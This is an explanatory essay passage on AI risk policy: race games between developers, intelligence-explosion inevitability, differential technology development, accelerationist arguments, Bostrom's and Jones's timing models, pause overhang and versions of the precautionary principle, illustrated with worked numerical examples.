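With these payoffs, the game is an arms race when the risk is below 45%. Between 45% and 90%, a player should build only if the other will. Above 90%, neither should build, whatever the other does. The numbers are invented and have no bearing on the actual risk from AI.

The players' beliefs about the risk matter as much as the risk itself, because a single optimist can pull a more cautious rival into a race. If one player thinks the chance of disaster is 10%, that player will build whatever the other does. The other may think the chance is 50%, but will then do better by building too, because a payoff of −6 is better than −10.

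Players can also be wrong about each other. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium could be used to make extremely powerful bombs and drawing his attention to Germany's actions. The United States eventually launched the Manhattan Project to beat Germany to the bomb, but Technology and Society notes that the Germans never mounted a sustained effort to build one.

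Verification can change what each player should do. Suppose the risk is 50%, and you are unsure whether your rival will keep an agreement not to build. Refraining is the better choice if you are at least 80% confident that the rival will refrain too. Inspections could provide that confidence without any punishment. Such confidence is harder to reach with more rivals. If five rivals are each independently 95% likely to keep the agreement, the chance that all of them do is only 77%.

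At a 20% risk, trust is not enough, because a player gains by cheating on a rival who refrains. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the other player to build too. The cheat then gets −3 instead of 5, so the average result of cheating is

5 − 8q

where q is the chance of detection. Cheating no longer pays if q is above 62.5%. If the cheat must also pay a penalty of 5 units when caught, the required chance of detection falls to about 38%. Inspections therefore don't have to be perfect, but they must work before the cheat has an unbeatable lead.

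A two-player game leaves out a lot, including the possibility that one player's safety research may help the other and, as Time points out, that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. Grace built a more detailed model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one version, the rival ignores safety, AI without safety work has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and half of your safety work benefits the rival. Your best choice is still to spend everything on safety, even though the rival is then certain to finish first. Grace admits that the model is probably not very good, but it shows that having a rival is not by itself enough reason to race.

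### Would an intelligence explosion happen anyway?

In November 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith argued in Noahpinion that if an intelligence explosion is possible, it will happen. He thinks governments and companies could slow AI if they became frightened enough, and some AI companies briefly paused parts of their work in 2026. But if an explosion begins once AI reaches some level of capability, halving the pace of progress would only delay it, for instance from 2032 to 2037. Preventing it would require a complete halt, which Smith considers impossible.

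He relies on a 1993 argument by the science fiction author Vernor Vinge, who wrote that the advantages of automation are so compelling that any country that forbids it will let someone else get it first. This is the rivalry argument again, and it depends on the same conditions. It is stronger for AI than for heritable genome editing because AI companies can profit at every step. It would be weaker if the leading countries believed the risk was high and were able to check on each other.

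Smith's arithmetic is correct for a threshold that depends only on capability. But some thresholds depend on other things, such as χ in Burtsev's formula, R = χa/σ. Here χ is the share of AI's potential contribution that a laboratory uses. If a is 3 and σ is 2, the loop stays below the threshold as long as χ is less than two thirds. A rule requiring people to check AI's work before it shapes the next model could lower χ without stopping research.

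This third option would be difficult to maintain. If AI became twice as helpful to research, so that a rose to 6, laboratories would have to keep χ below one third. They would have a growing incentive to break the rule, and compliance would be harder to monitor than data-centre construction. Spending less on research would slow progress without lowering R. Smith is therefore right that a general slowdown might only postpone the threshold, but wrong that a complete halt is the only alternative.

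His claim is also difficult to test because it has no deadline. Suppose an international limit on AI has a 5% chance of failing each year. It has a 60% chance of surviving 10 years, a 36% chance of surviving 20 and an 8% chance of surviving 50. It will almost certainly fail in the end, as Smith would predict, but it lasts 20 years on average. Grace describes a habit of treating any delay that can't last forever as worthless. Smith doesn't go quite that far, but he dismisses a delay of two to five years as "small potatoes". The value of a longer delay depends on what people would do with the time and what they would give up by waiting.

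## Can progress be redirected instead of slowed?

One reason to slow a dangerous technology is to gain time to build protection against it. If people can build that protection sooner, they may need less delay, or none. Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed this in *Existential Risks* (2002) because he thought governments couldn't fully enforce a ban, and a single violation could be fatal if the banned technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. He argued that governments could still influence how fast each technology develops and which comes first.

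The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if all of them arrive eventually. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, observes that nothing forced people to start crossing oceans before they had vaccines. If vaccines had come first, the Americas might have escaped their worst epidemics. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes further and treats only certain orderings as dangerous. But it assumes that a civilisation with every possible technology would be safe, and nobody knows whether every weapon has a defence.

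Sandberg distinguishes three kinds of risk-reducing technology. Safety technologies modify the dangerous thing itself (carbon capture at a power plant), defensive technologies reduce the harm it does (a vaccine), and substitutes do the same job with less risk (solar panels instead of coal). In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) add that the approach is useful only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. They find that both are sometimes possible, and they offer the approach as a source of policy options, not a replacement for other rules.

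### Two years early or two years late

Suppose a new weapon becomes available in year 10. Without a defence, there is a 10% chance each year that somebody uses it to cause a catastrophe. A defence reduces that chance to 0.5%.

| Defence arrives | Years without protection | Chance of catastrophe in the weapon's first 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Year 8 | 0 | 9.5% |
| Year 12 | 2 | 26% |
| Year 14 | 4 | 39% |

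From year 12 onwards, the first two histories contain the same technologies, so the whole difference between them comes from two unprotected years. Finishing the defence before year 8 would gain nothing in this example, and delaying the weapon by two years is as good as finishing a late defence two years sooner.

Slowing everything equally can backfire. If a weapon due in year 10 and a defence due in year 12 both take twice as long, they arrive in years 20 and 24, and the unprotected period doubles from two years to four. Bostrom argued similarly for getting superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because it would shorten the gap between dangerous nanomachines and defences against them. He thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts more weight on those dangers. It argues that delaying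 AI by an extra year could be worthwhile even if nobody can delay other technologies, but that a delay of centuries would not be, because safety research would bring smaller and smaller gains while other threats kept appearing.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) includes a model in which faster science also favours defence. Large organisations work at the frontier, while small, dangerous groups lag some years behind. With a 20-year lag, the frontier is 1.5 times as advanced as the small groups if science advances 2% a year, and 2.2 times as advanced if it advances 4% a year. If AI gives the small groups half of what they lack, these ratios fall to 1.2 and 1.4. If it gives them all of it, faster science no longer helps defence.

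Both arguments for speed assume that defences speed up too, but a clinical trial or a new law may take three years however fast the laboratories work. A slow response isn't always inadequate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that existing restrictions may already cover a new ability, or that companies may hold it back until better controls are ready. It is therefore more useful to estimate the number of years without protection, which can't be found by comparing speeds.

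### What researchers choose to work on

Changing the order means getting researchers to work on different things. Economists call the study of what steers them directed technical change. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) presents a model in which scientists improve either clean or dirty energy machines, whichever they expect to be more profitable. Prices favour the less developed technology, because its output is scarcer. Market size favours the technology with more users. Past knowledge favours the more advanced one, because each improvement builds on a better machine.

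If clean and dirty energy can easily replace each other, market size and past knowledge win, and research flows to whichever technology is already ahead. Fossil fuels start ahead, so without intervention the model ends in environmental disaster. When research is equally likely to succeed in both sectors, and leaving out a small correction, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is

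(A_c/A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

Here A_c and A_d are the quality of clean and dirty technology, and α is the share of income spent on machines. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily one kind of energy replaces the other. Acemoglu and colleagues set α at 1/3 and try an ε of 3, which makes the exponent 4/3.

If clean technology is half as good as dirty technology, clean research earns 40% as much as dirty research, and the government has to add a subsidy of about 150% to attract scientists to it. Clean technology then improves by 2% a year while dirty technology does not improve, so it catches up in 35 years. After that, clean research earns more even without the subsidy, so the subsidy can end. If the government waits ten years, dirty technology gets further ahead, and the subsidy has to start at about 230% and last 45 years.

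Whether a temporary subsidy can prevent environmental disaster depends on ε, the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty inputs. With α, the share of machines in production, at 1/3, a temporary subsidy is enough if ε is at least 1.5 and the environment starts in good enough condition. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, the intervention has to be permanent because economic growth keeps raising demand for dirty energy. Below 1, only an end to growth prevents disaster. Acemoglu and colleagues think high values of ε are realistic but didn't estimate them. They also recommend a carbon tax alongside the subsidy. In one of their simulations, a government that relied on the tax alone had to set it 40 times higher at the start.

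Inventors respond to prices. Aghion et al., in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, examined car patents in 80 countries and found that firms facing higher fuel prices, taxes included, patented more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less combustion-engine technology. Firms also tended to stay with the kind of technology they had worked on before. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, describe ample evidence that inventors respond to energy prices. This is good evidence that policy can steer research. It is harder to test whether the new direction lasts once the policy ends.

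The result also applies only to technologies that can substitute for the risky one. An AI system that does the same work as a riskier one could take over its market and then attract researchers without further support, but a tool for monitoring the riskier system can't. Similarly, a cheap vaccine makes a biological weapon less useful only by blunting the attack, and vaccine research may need public money for as long as the threat exists.

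### Solar power

Solar power is the best real example of a substitute that early support helped make competitive. Sandberg reports that the price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of total shipments. At that rate, after ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, a module costs 11% of its original price.

Suppose solar power starts at four times the price of its competitor, and its price falls 20% each time cumulative production doubles. It needs about 6.2 doublings to match the competitor's price, which means cumulative production must reach 74 times its initial level. If each doubling takes three years, subsidies have to keep sales growing for about 19 years. After that, solar modules sell without subsidies, and the extra sales lower their price further. Nuclear power, by contrast, became more expensive when construction slowed.

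The 20% figure probably overstates the effect of a subsidy, because part of the correlation comes from lower prices increasing sales. Solar power also had the advantages that people could easily measure whether a new panel was better and that years of modest support were enough. Sandberg contrasts solar power with the Manhattan and Apollo projects, which probably sped up their technologies by a decade or more but took a noticeable share of the US budget.

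### Lock-in and the Collingridge dilemma

Chance can decide which technology gets ahead. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled two technologies, A and B, that become more valuable as more people adopt them. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose each earlier buyer adds one unit to a technology's value, and a natural preference is worth five. At first everyone buys what they like, and the lead changes at random. But once A is six buyers ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, so its lead only grows.

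On average, one technology wins after 36 purchases. A government that gives A three extra buyers at the start raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. Once A is 106 buyers ahead, the government would have to pay for 101 purchases of B in a row before anyone chose B freely. In Arthur's general version, the technologies can improve at different rates, so the winner may be the one that serves people worse in the long run.

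The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous supposed example of a market settling on the worse technology. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that it survived because typists had learned it and manufacturers built what typists knew, although the rival Dvorak layout was faster. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was weak and that August Dvorak himself had been involved in some of it. Their reply does not refute Arthur's mathematics, but it shows how hard it is to prove that a real case fits.

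Arthur's numbers illustrate the Collingridge dilemma. At the start, three buyers are enough to change which technology wins, but nobody knows which one they should choose. By the time people know, it takes 101 buyers. Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to correct later. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a related approach, in which a regulator limits how fast a technology can scale up and adjusts the limit as it learns about the harms. The extra time can also be used to add safeguards, which may be harder to do once the technology has scaled up. This approach still slows the technology, at least at first.

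The dilemma has exceptions. Sandbrink and colleagues argued in an earlier version of their paper that differential development can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. Clean energy is an example, since fossil fuels had dominated for generations before solar power became cheap. But clean energy could still help at that stage because the damage from burning coal builds up slowly.

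### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, built a political programme on similar ideas. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responds to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen that called for faster progress through markets. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that pursuing profit won't by itself lead to the right direction. He calls his position d/acc, where the d stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential.

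Buterin differs from Bostrom mainly in favouring decentralisation. In 2002 Bostrom favoured surveillance technology and was prepared to accept pre-emptive force against a country that refused to control an extremely dangerous technology. Buterin wants protection that works without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". His examples include clean indoor air, vaccines that any modern medical centre could make from public instructions, and more secure software.

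Such defences can work without being perfect. If each person with a virus infects 1.5 others, and air filtering cuts transmission by a quarter, the reproduction number falls to about 1.13. If masks and home tests cut transmission by another quarter, the number falls to about 0.84 and the outbreak dies out.

About a year later, Buterin (2025) wrote in *d/acc* that the most compelling criticism of this programme came from people who expected human-level AI in about three years and superintelligence three years after that, too soon for most defences. He responded with two kinds of regulation. The milder one is legal liability, which could extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe, giving them a reason to secure it. If that isn't enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would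 stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week, and the approval would cover all of the chips or none.

Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what now takes a supercomputer. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a 90% cut in computing power offsets about two years of that progress, and a 99% cut about four. The proposal is still a large concession, since even the leading advocate of redirecting technology wants the option of slowing it when time is short.

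Buterin later sounded less hopeful about slowing AI. In February 2026, Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) quoted him on choosing a positive direction over "undifferentiated acceleration". By November, Dobler (2026) reported in *Vitalik Buterin warnt* that Buterin considered trying to slow AI hopeless and feared that only a few people would be kept safe. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes his objections to "Plan C", in which safety-minded laboratories would build a lead over rivals they trusted less and then push for a worldwide halt. He thought this would concentrate power and breed mistrust among the laboratories themselves, and argued for wider access to open models and stronger defences everywhere. If he is right that slowing AI won't work, those defences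 have to be ready in time, and he said in 2025 that they might not be if timelines were short.

### Is AI too general to steer?

Many technologies serve both attack and defence. An AI that finds flaws in software, for example, helps whoever runs it. Bostrom counted developments as neutral for security if they help both sides equally. Sandberg warns that redirecting progress is poorly suited to general-purpose technologies because their effects are hard to predict. Experts also misjudge narrower inventions. Soviet censors in the 1960s let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, and American engineers used it to develop stealth bombers.

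Buterin replies that some fields favour the defender once people do the work. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* reports his argument that an AI able to prove hard mathematical theorems could also prove that a program is secure. An attacker with an equally good AI would then find nothing to exploit. But "secure" is hard to define, and Buterin concedes that a definition can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something. The argument is promising for new software, but hospitals and power stations will run old, unproven programs for years. The argument also has no obvious counterpart in biology.

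Safety research can also make AI more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model on the ratings. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow people's intentions, but it also made chatbots much more useful, which drew more money into the field. The effect of such work on risk depends on how far it moves each arrival date. In the weapon example, a project that brings the defence forward by three years and the weapon by one still removes the unprotected period, but a project that brings both forward by one year leaves the gap unchanged. Estimating these shifts for real research is mostly guesswork. However, companies will adopt a safety method that improves their product even if no law requires it.

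Somebody also has to choose the direction, and they can abuse that power. Sandberg recalls that Canada banned margarine for decades, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for the ban. Buterin suggests spreading the choice more widely. In the "deep funding" scheme he describes, human jurors compare small samples of public projects, and competing AI models extend the jurors' judgements to the rest.

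Sandberg offers a simpler defence of letting many funders decide independently. Suppose ten funders consider a useful protective project, and each has an 80% chance of wrongly rejecting it. The chance that at least one pays for it is still 89%. But the same arithmetic applies to dangerous projects. If ten laboratories each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging one safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 40%. Independent funding therefore suits work that is harmless if it fails, but is a poor safeguard when experts disagree about whether a project is a defence or a threat, as with making viruses more transmissible in order to study them.

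## Why do accelerationists see delay as the greater risk?

Buterin wants to speed up defences, but he has also wanted the option of slowing AI. Most other accelerationists reject that option. They argue that delay has victims too, who are easy to overlook because they die of ordinary diseases or in disasters that better technology would have prevented.

Accelerationists agree on little beyond the view that delay is the greater risk. Some expect AI to cross a threshold and look forward to it, while others see AI as only a very useful industry.

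### From Nick Land to Jensen Huang

In the 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land described capital and technology as a single process that drives itself. In his account, profits pay for better machines, which bring in more profits, and eventually the process no longer needs human direction. Land expected and welcomed this change of regime. He thought people could do little to stop it, so his view is also a form of technological determinism.

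Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a left-wing alternative to Land's accelerationism in 2013. They accused him of confusing speed with acceleration, because capitalism can speed up without becoming anything else. They wanted to use automation and planning to get beyond capitalism, and later called for a basic income and a shorter working week. They hoped for a political threshold, which people would have to organise to reach.

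Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on social media in 2022. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argues that thermodynamics favours systems that get better at capturing and using energy, including intelligent civilisation. He concludes that people should help civilisation grow, and the movement looks forward to a singularity. Even if the physics is right, his conclusion doesn't follow, because a process can be very good at releasing stored energy, as a forest fire is, without anyone having a duty to help it.

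Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto borrows Land's picture of a "techno-capital machine" but expects it to serve people. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, Andreessen imagines intelligence and energy reinforcing each other, leading to abundance through persistent, incremental progress. His account therefore has a feedback loop but no point at which the rules change. He treats stagnation, regulation and the precautionary principle as enemies. Oldenburg and Papyshev also note that he dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists" and trusts markets to spread the gains. That trust is the weak point in his argument, because prices reflect what a product does for its buyer but not the harm it might do to others.

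The growth-minded politics of 2026 does not depend on this philosophy or on the idea of a threshold. President Donald Trump has treated AI mainly as a source of growth and a contest with China. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, has dismissed talk of AI ending the world as science fiction.

Accelerationists differ on whether AI will bring a change of regime, and this limits what each can consistently promise. If AI is an ordinary industry, delaying it means slower growth and later medicines. Only someone who expects a change of regime can say that delay would deprive people of thousand-year lives, and that person must also take the dangers of such a change seriously.

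### Time spent in danger

Researchers distinguish between state risks and transition risks. A state risk lasts as long as a situation does, like the risk of nuclear war while countries keep nuclear weapons. A transition risk comes once, with the arrival of a new technology.

With a state risk of 0.5% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 39% over 100 years and 22% over 50 years. An accelerationist can therefore agree that the world is in great danger and conclude that it should move quickly towards something that would end the danger, such as an AI able to protect humanity.

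But haste can make the transition itself more dangerous. Suppose a careful transition after 100 years has a one-off risk of 10%, and a hasty one after 50 years has a risk of 30%. The total risk, including the risk accumulated before the transition, is then about 45% on both paths.

Haste has less benefit when the yearly risk is lower. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 from other human-made ones. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* combines these into about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. Spread over a century, 8% is less than 0.1% a year. At that rate, hurrying in the example would be worthwhile only if the transition risk, which is 10% without hurrying, stayed below about 14%.

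Bostrom's argument for getting superintelligence before nanotechnology applies to these dangers too. The total risk is 10% if AI comes first and removes them, and about 17% if it comes last. But this assumes AI would be just as dangerous after decades of further safety research.

### A model in which faster is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give the argument about time a more general form. In the simplest version, the yearly risk δ depends only on the level of technology, A. If technology advances at speed s, the risk that accumulates over the whole of history is

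X = ∫ (δ/s) dA

and the chance of surviving is e^(−X). Doubling the speed everywhere halves the time spent at each level, and so halves X.

Suppose technology passes through three stages, with yearly risks of 0.1%, 1% and 0.1%, and is safe after that.

| Length of each stage | Risk in the first 50 years | Risk over all three stages |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 5% | 45% |
| 25 years | 24% | 26% |

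People on the faster path face far more danger in the first 50 years because they reach the most dangerous stage sooner, but humanity is more likely to survive in the long run. Judging the two paths only by the next few decades would therefore lead to the wrong choice.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a second reason for speed. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and are willing to give up more of it for safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and then fall, as pollution has in many rich countries, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

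This second step depends on how governments behave. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the model, a reader objects that countries, however rich, build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. The objection seems right, since the richest countries still keep large nuclear arsenals. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can raise the total risk if policy fails badly enough.

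Another reader, in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, asks what would happen if growth stopped for 1,000 years. In the model, the yearly risk would stay constant, so the total risk would keep growing. The reader instead expects the yearly risk to fall almost to zero because nobody would be inventing new dangers. The truth probably lies between the two, since existing weapons wouldn't disappear but people might get better at living with them. The argument for speed is stronger the more of the danger comes from technologies that already exist rather than from inventing new ones.

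The model can also include the danger of invention. In a passage in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that doing risky experiments sooner doesn't change their total risk if nothing but the date changes. But if risk rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, faster growth makes the transition more dangerous. There may then be a safest speed, which is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

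Even if the safest speed is above zero, it could be slower than today's. Suppose state risks add 0.4 to X at the present speed and transition risks add 0.1. At v times the present speed, state risks add 0.4/v. If the yearly transition risk grows with the square of the speed, doubling the speed quadruples that yearly risk but halves the number of years, so transition risks add 0.1v. The total is lowest when v is 2, twice the present speed. If state risks instead add 0.1 at the present speed and transition risks add 0.4, the total is lowest when v is 0.5, half the present speed.

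According to the abstract of a later version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the safest growth rate "may easily be high". Whether it is depends on the balance between the two kinds of risk, which nobody has measured for AI. The model is a good argument against stopping technology forever, but a much weaker one against slowing a single dangerous technology for a few years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* draws the opposite lesson from standard growth models. If societies rightly care more about safety as they get richer, safety probably deserves more weight than faster growth, other things being equal.

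### How much risk is extra wealth worth?

Other accelerationist arguments are based on what people would gain from advanced AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for much faster growth.

In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so society should keep using AI. If the risk is 2% a year, the loss is 12% and society should stop at once.

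As people get richer, they have more to lose, and at some point using the AI is no longer worth the risk. That point depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, people should then use the AI for 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have taken a one in three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

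Jones then considers a one-off risk from adopting the AI. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

| γ | 10% growth a year | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The numbers in the middle column are small because, when γ is 2, even infinite consumption adds little to the value of a year of life. If a year at today's consumption is worth 6 units, a year with infinite consumption is worth only 7. That gain would justify a one-in-seven (14%) risk. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide about half of the gain anyway, which lowers the justified risk to 7%.

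*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where risk builds up as AI makes people richer. If γ is above 1, society should tolerate very little existential risk, however much faster the economy grows.

The case for taking large risks therefore rests mainly on longer lives. Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and no medical gains, it lowers the risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate for everyone who will ever live, the added weight raises the acceptable risk to 91%.

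Jones points out two important omissions in his model. It treats a 10% risk of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think extinction is much worse. It also leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to include pauses, and in August 2025 corrected an error in his code. In the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

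Some medical gains may not need the riskiest AI. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argue that limiting the automation of AI research need not slow innovation overall. Companies could move chips and staff to applied tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This would reduce the lives lost to a delay, though somebody would have to make sure that the resources moved. An accelerationist can still reply that no applied tool is likely to cure ageing.

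### Bostrom's risky operation

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the most detailed case against a long delay, although Bostrom once worked mainly on preventing human extinction. The paper compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive now will eventually die unless medicine changes radically.

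He assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average, and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by keeping their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching. If waiting makes AI safer, then under the model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in AI risk outweighs the deaths from other causes. The table gives the best waiting time for several starting levels of AI risk. The last column, derived from Bostrom's formula, gives the risk at which waiting is no longer worthwhile.

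| Yearly fall in AI risk | Wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Stop waiting at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

Very slow safety research makes waiting pointless, and very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary. The best time to launch also depends heavily on how much people care about the distant future. In the basic model, if AI never gets any safer and the risk is 50%, the best choice is to launch at once, but this changes to never launching if people discount future years by 3% a year.

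The model exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. To get an average of 40 more years, Bostrom gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. The 170,000 deaths a day that he cites come to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. With 0.8% in the formula, the 19% in the table falls to about 6%. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the right figure for a long wait is somewhere in between.

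A second questionable assumption is that death rates would drop as soon as a launch succeeded. Bostrom himself doubts that slightly weaker AI would save many lives quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and take time to reach people around the world. A superintelligence might speed up these steps, but they would probably still delay some of its benefits.

The strongest criticism concerns Bostrom's deliberate choice to consider only people alive today. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) instead weighs the risk from AI against other risks to humanity as a whole. If AI risk falls by 10% a year and the other risks are 0.5% a year, humanity maximizes its chance of survival by waiting until AI risk is about 4.5%. With Ord's lower estimates for the other risks, the figure is below 1%. The same rate of safety progress can therefore justify launching when AI risk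 is 19% or when it is less than 1%, depending on whether the aim is to save people now alive or to avoid extinction.

In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to leaving out future generations and doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the model's risks in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, another critic observes that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality (3% would have been enough by Bostrom's first formula).

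Bostrom answers that this way of counting deserves some weight, though he doesn't claim it is the right one. That is reasonable, since most people care more about their living relatives than about strangers in the year 3000. But his answer means that he isn't recommending the 97% figure as an acceptable level of risk.

His practical advice is also less hasty than that figure suggests. He expects safety research to go fastest once a company has a system ready to deploy, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their work. He often favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This requires a company with enough of a lead to stop at the critical moment, and he says the leading company is only a few months ahead.

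### Does a pause store up a jump?

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early, so people dismiss it as pointless and refuse to pause later, or it might exempt military projects and shift research to them. A more technical worry is overhang. If companies stop training larger models but chips and algorithms keep improving, the unused improvements pile up. When the pause ends, AI could advance suddenly, in a world with no experience of the models in between.

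If the computing power available for the largest training run triples every year, the largest run after a three-year pause could use 27 times as much as the largest run before it. By the conversion Cunningham and colleagues used, this increase is worth about 22 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or nearly a year and a half of progress at the recent pace of 15 points a year. Better algorithms would add to the jump in capability.

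Even so, the stored computing power would only take AI to roughly where it would have been without the pause. If the danger comes from reaching a certain level of ability, people have still gained three years. The jump at the end of the pause makes things worse if the danger comes from the speed of change, as in the equation where a system can follow slow changes but not fast ones. It also does so if people learn to handle powerful AI mainly by living with weaker versions.

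The size of the overhang depends on how the pause is designed. Companies buy chips partly to train better models, so a pause would probably reduce their orders, although they would still need chips to run existing models. Algorithms may also improve more slowly if nobody can test new ones at large scale. Governments could lift the limit in stages. If the largest permitted training run tripled every six months, it would take 18 months to use up the 27-fold increase.

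A pause can end gradually only if the agreement lasts until then. If the agreement collapses because one country cheats, everyone may rush to use their stored chips at once. A very long pause would also run into the limit Buterin saw in his own plan, since home computers might eventually be powerful enough. The overhang argument is therefore a serious objection to long or fragile pauses, but it has little force against the short, late pause Bostrom favours, since the computing power available would grow only about 1.3-fold in three months.

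## What does precaution require when the threshold's position is unknown?

Bostrom's plan to hurry towards superintelligence and pause just before reaching it works only if somebody can tell when to stop. People with precautionary views doubt that anybody can, so they want restraint to start earlier. How much earlier depends on how strong a version of the precautionary principle they accept, and on what they assume about a threshold they can't locate.

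### From Rio to ruin

The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) contains the weakest of the well-known versions of the precautionary principle. Where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version doesn't oblige a government to take any particular measure, and it applies only to measures that are worth what they cost.

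SEHN's *Wingspread Statement* (1998) came out of a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, leaves out the Rio version's condition about cost, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Applied to AI, the Rio version would let a government restrict a model before anyone had proved it dangerous, while the Wingspread version would require the company to show that the model was safe.

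Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, demand more than either but apply their rule to far fewer cases. It covers only "ruin", meaning irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system, such as human extinction. Where an action could cause ruin, they argue, nobody should go ahead without near-certainty that it is safe, however large the benefits. For everything else they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They accept small amounts of nuclear power because the damage from an accident is local, but want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and cross-breed with wild plants.

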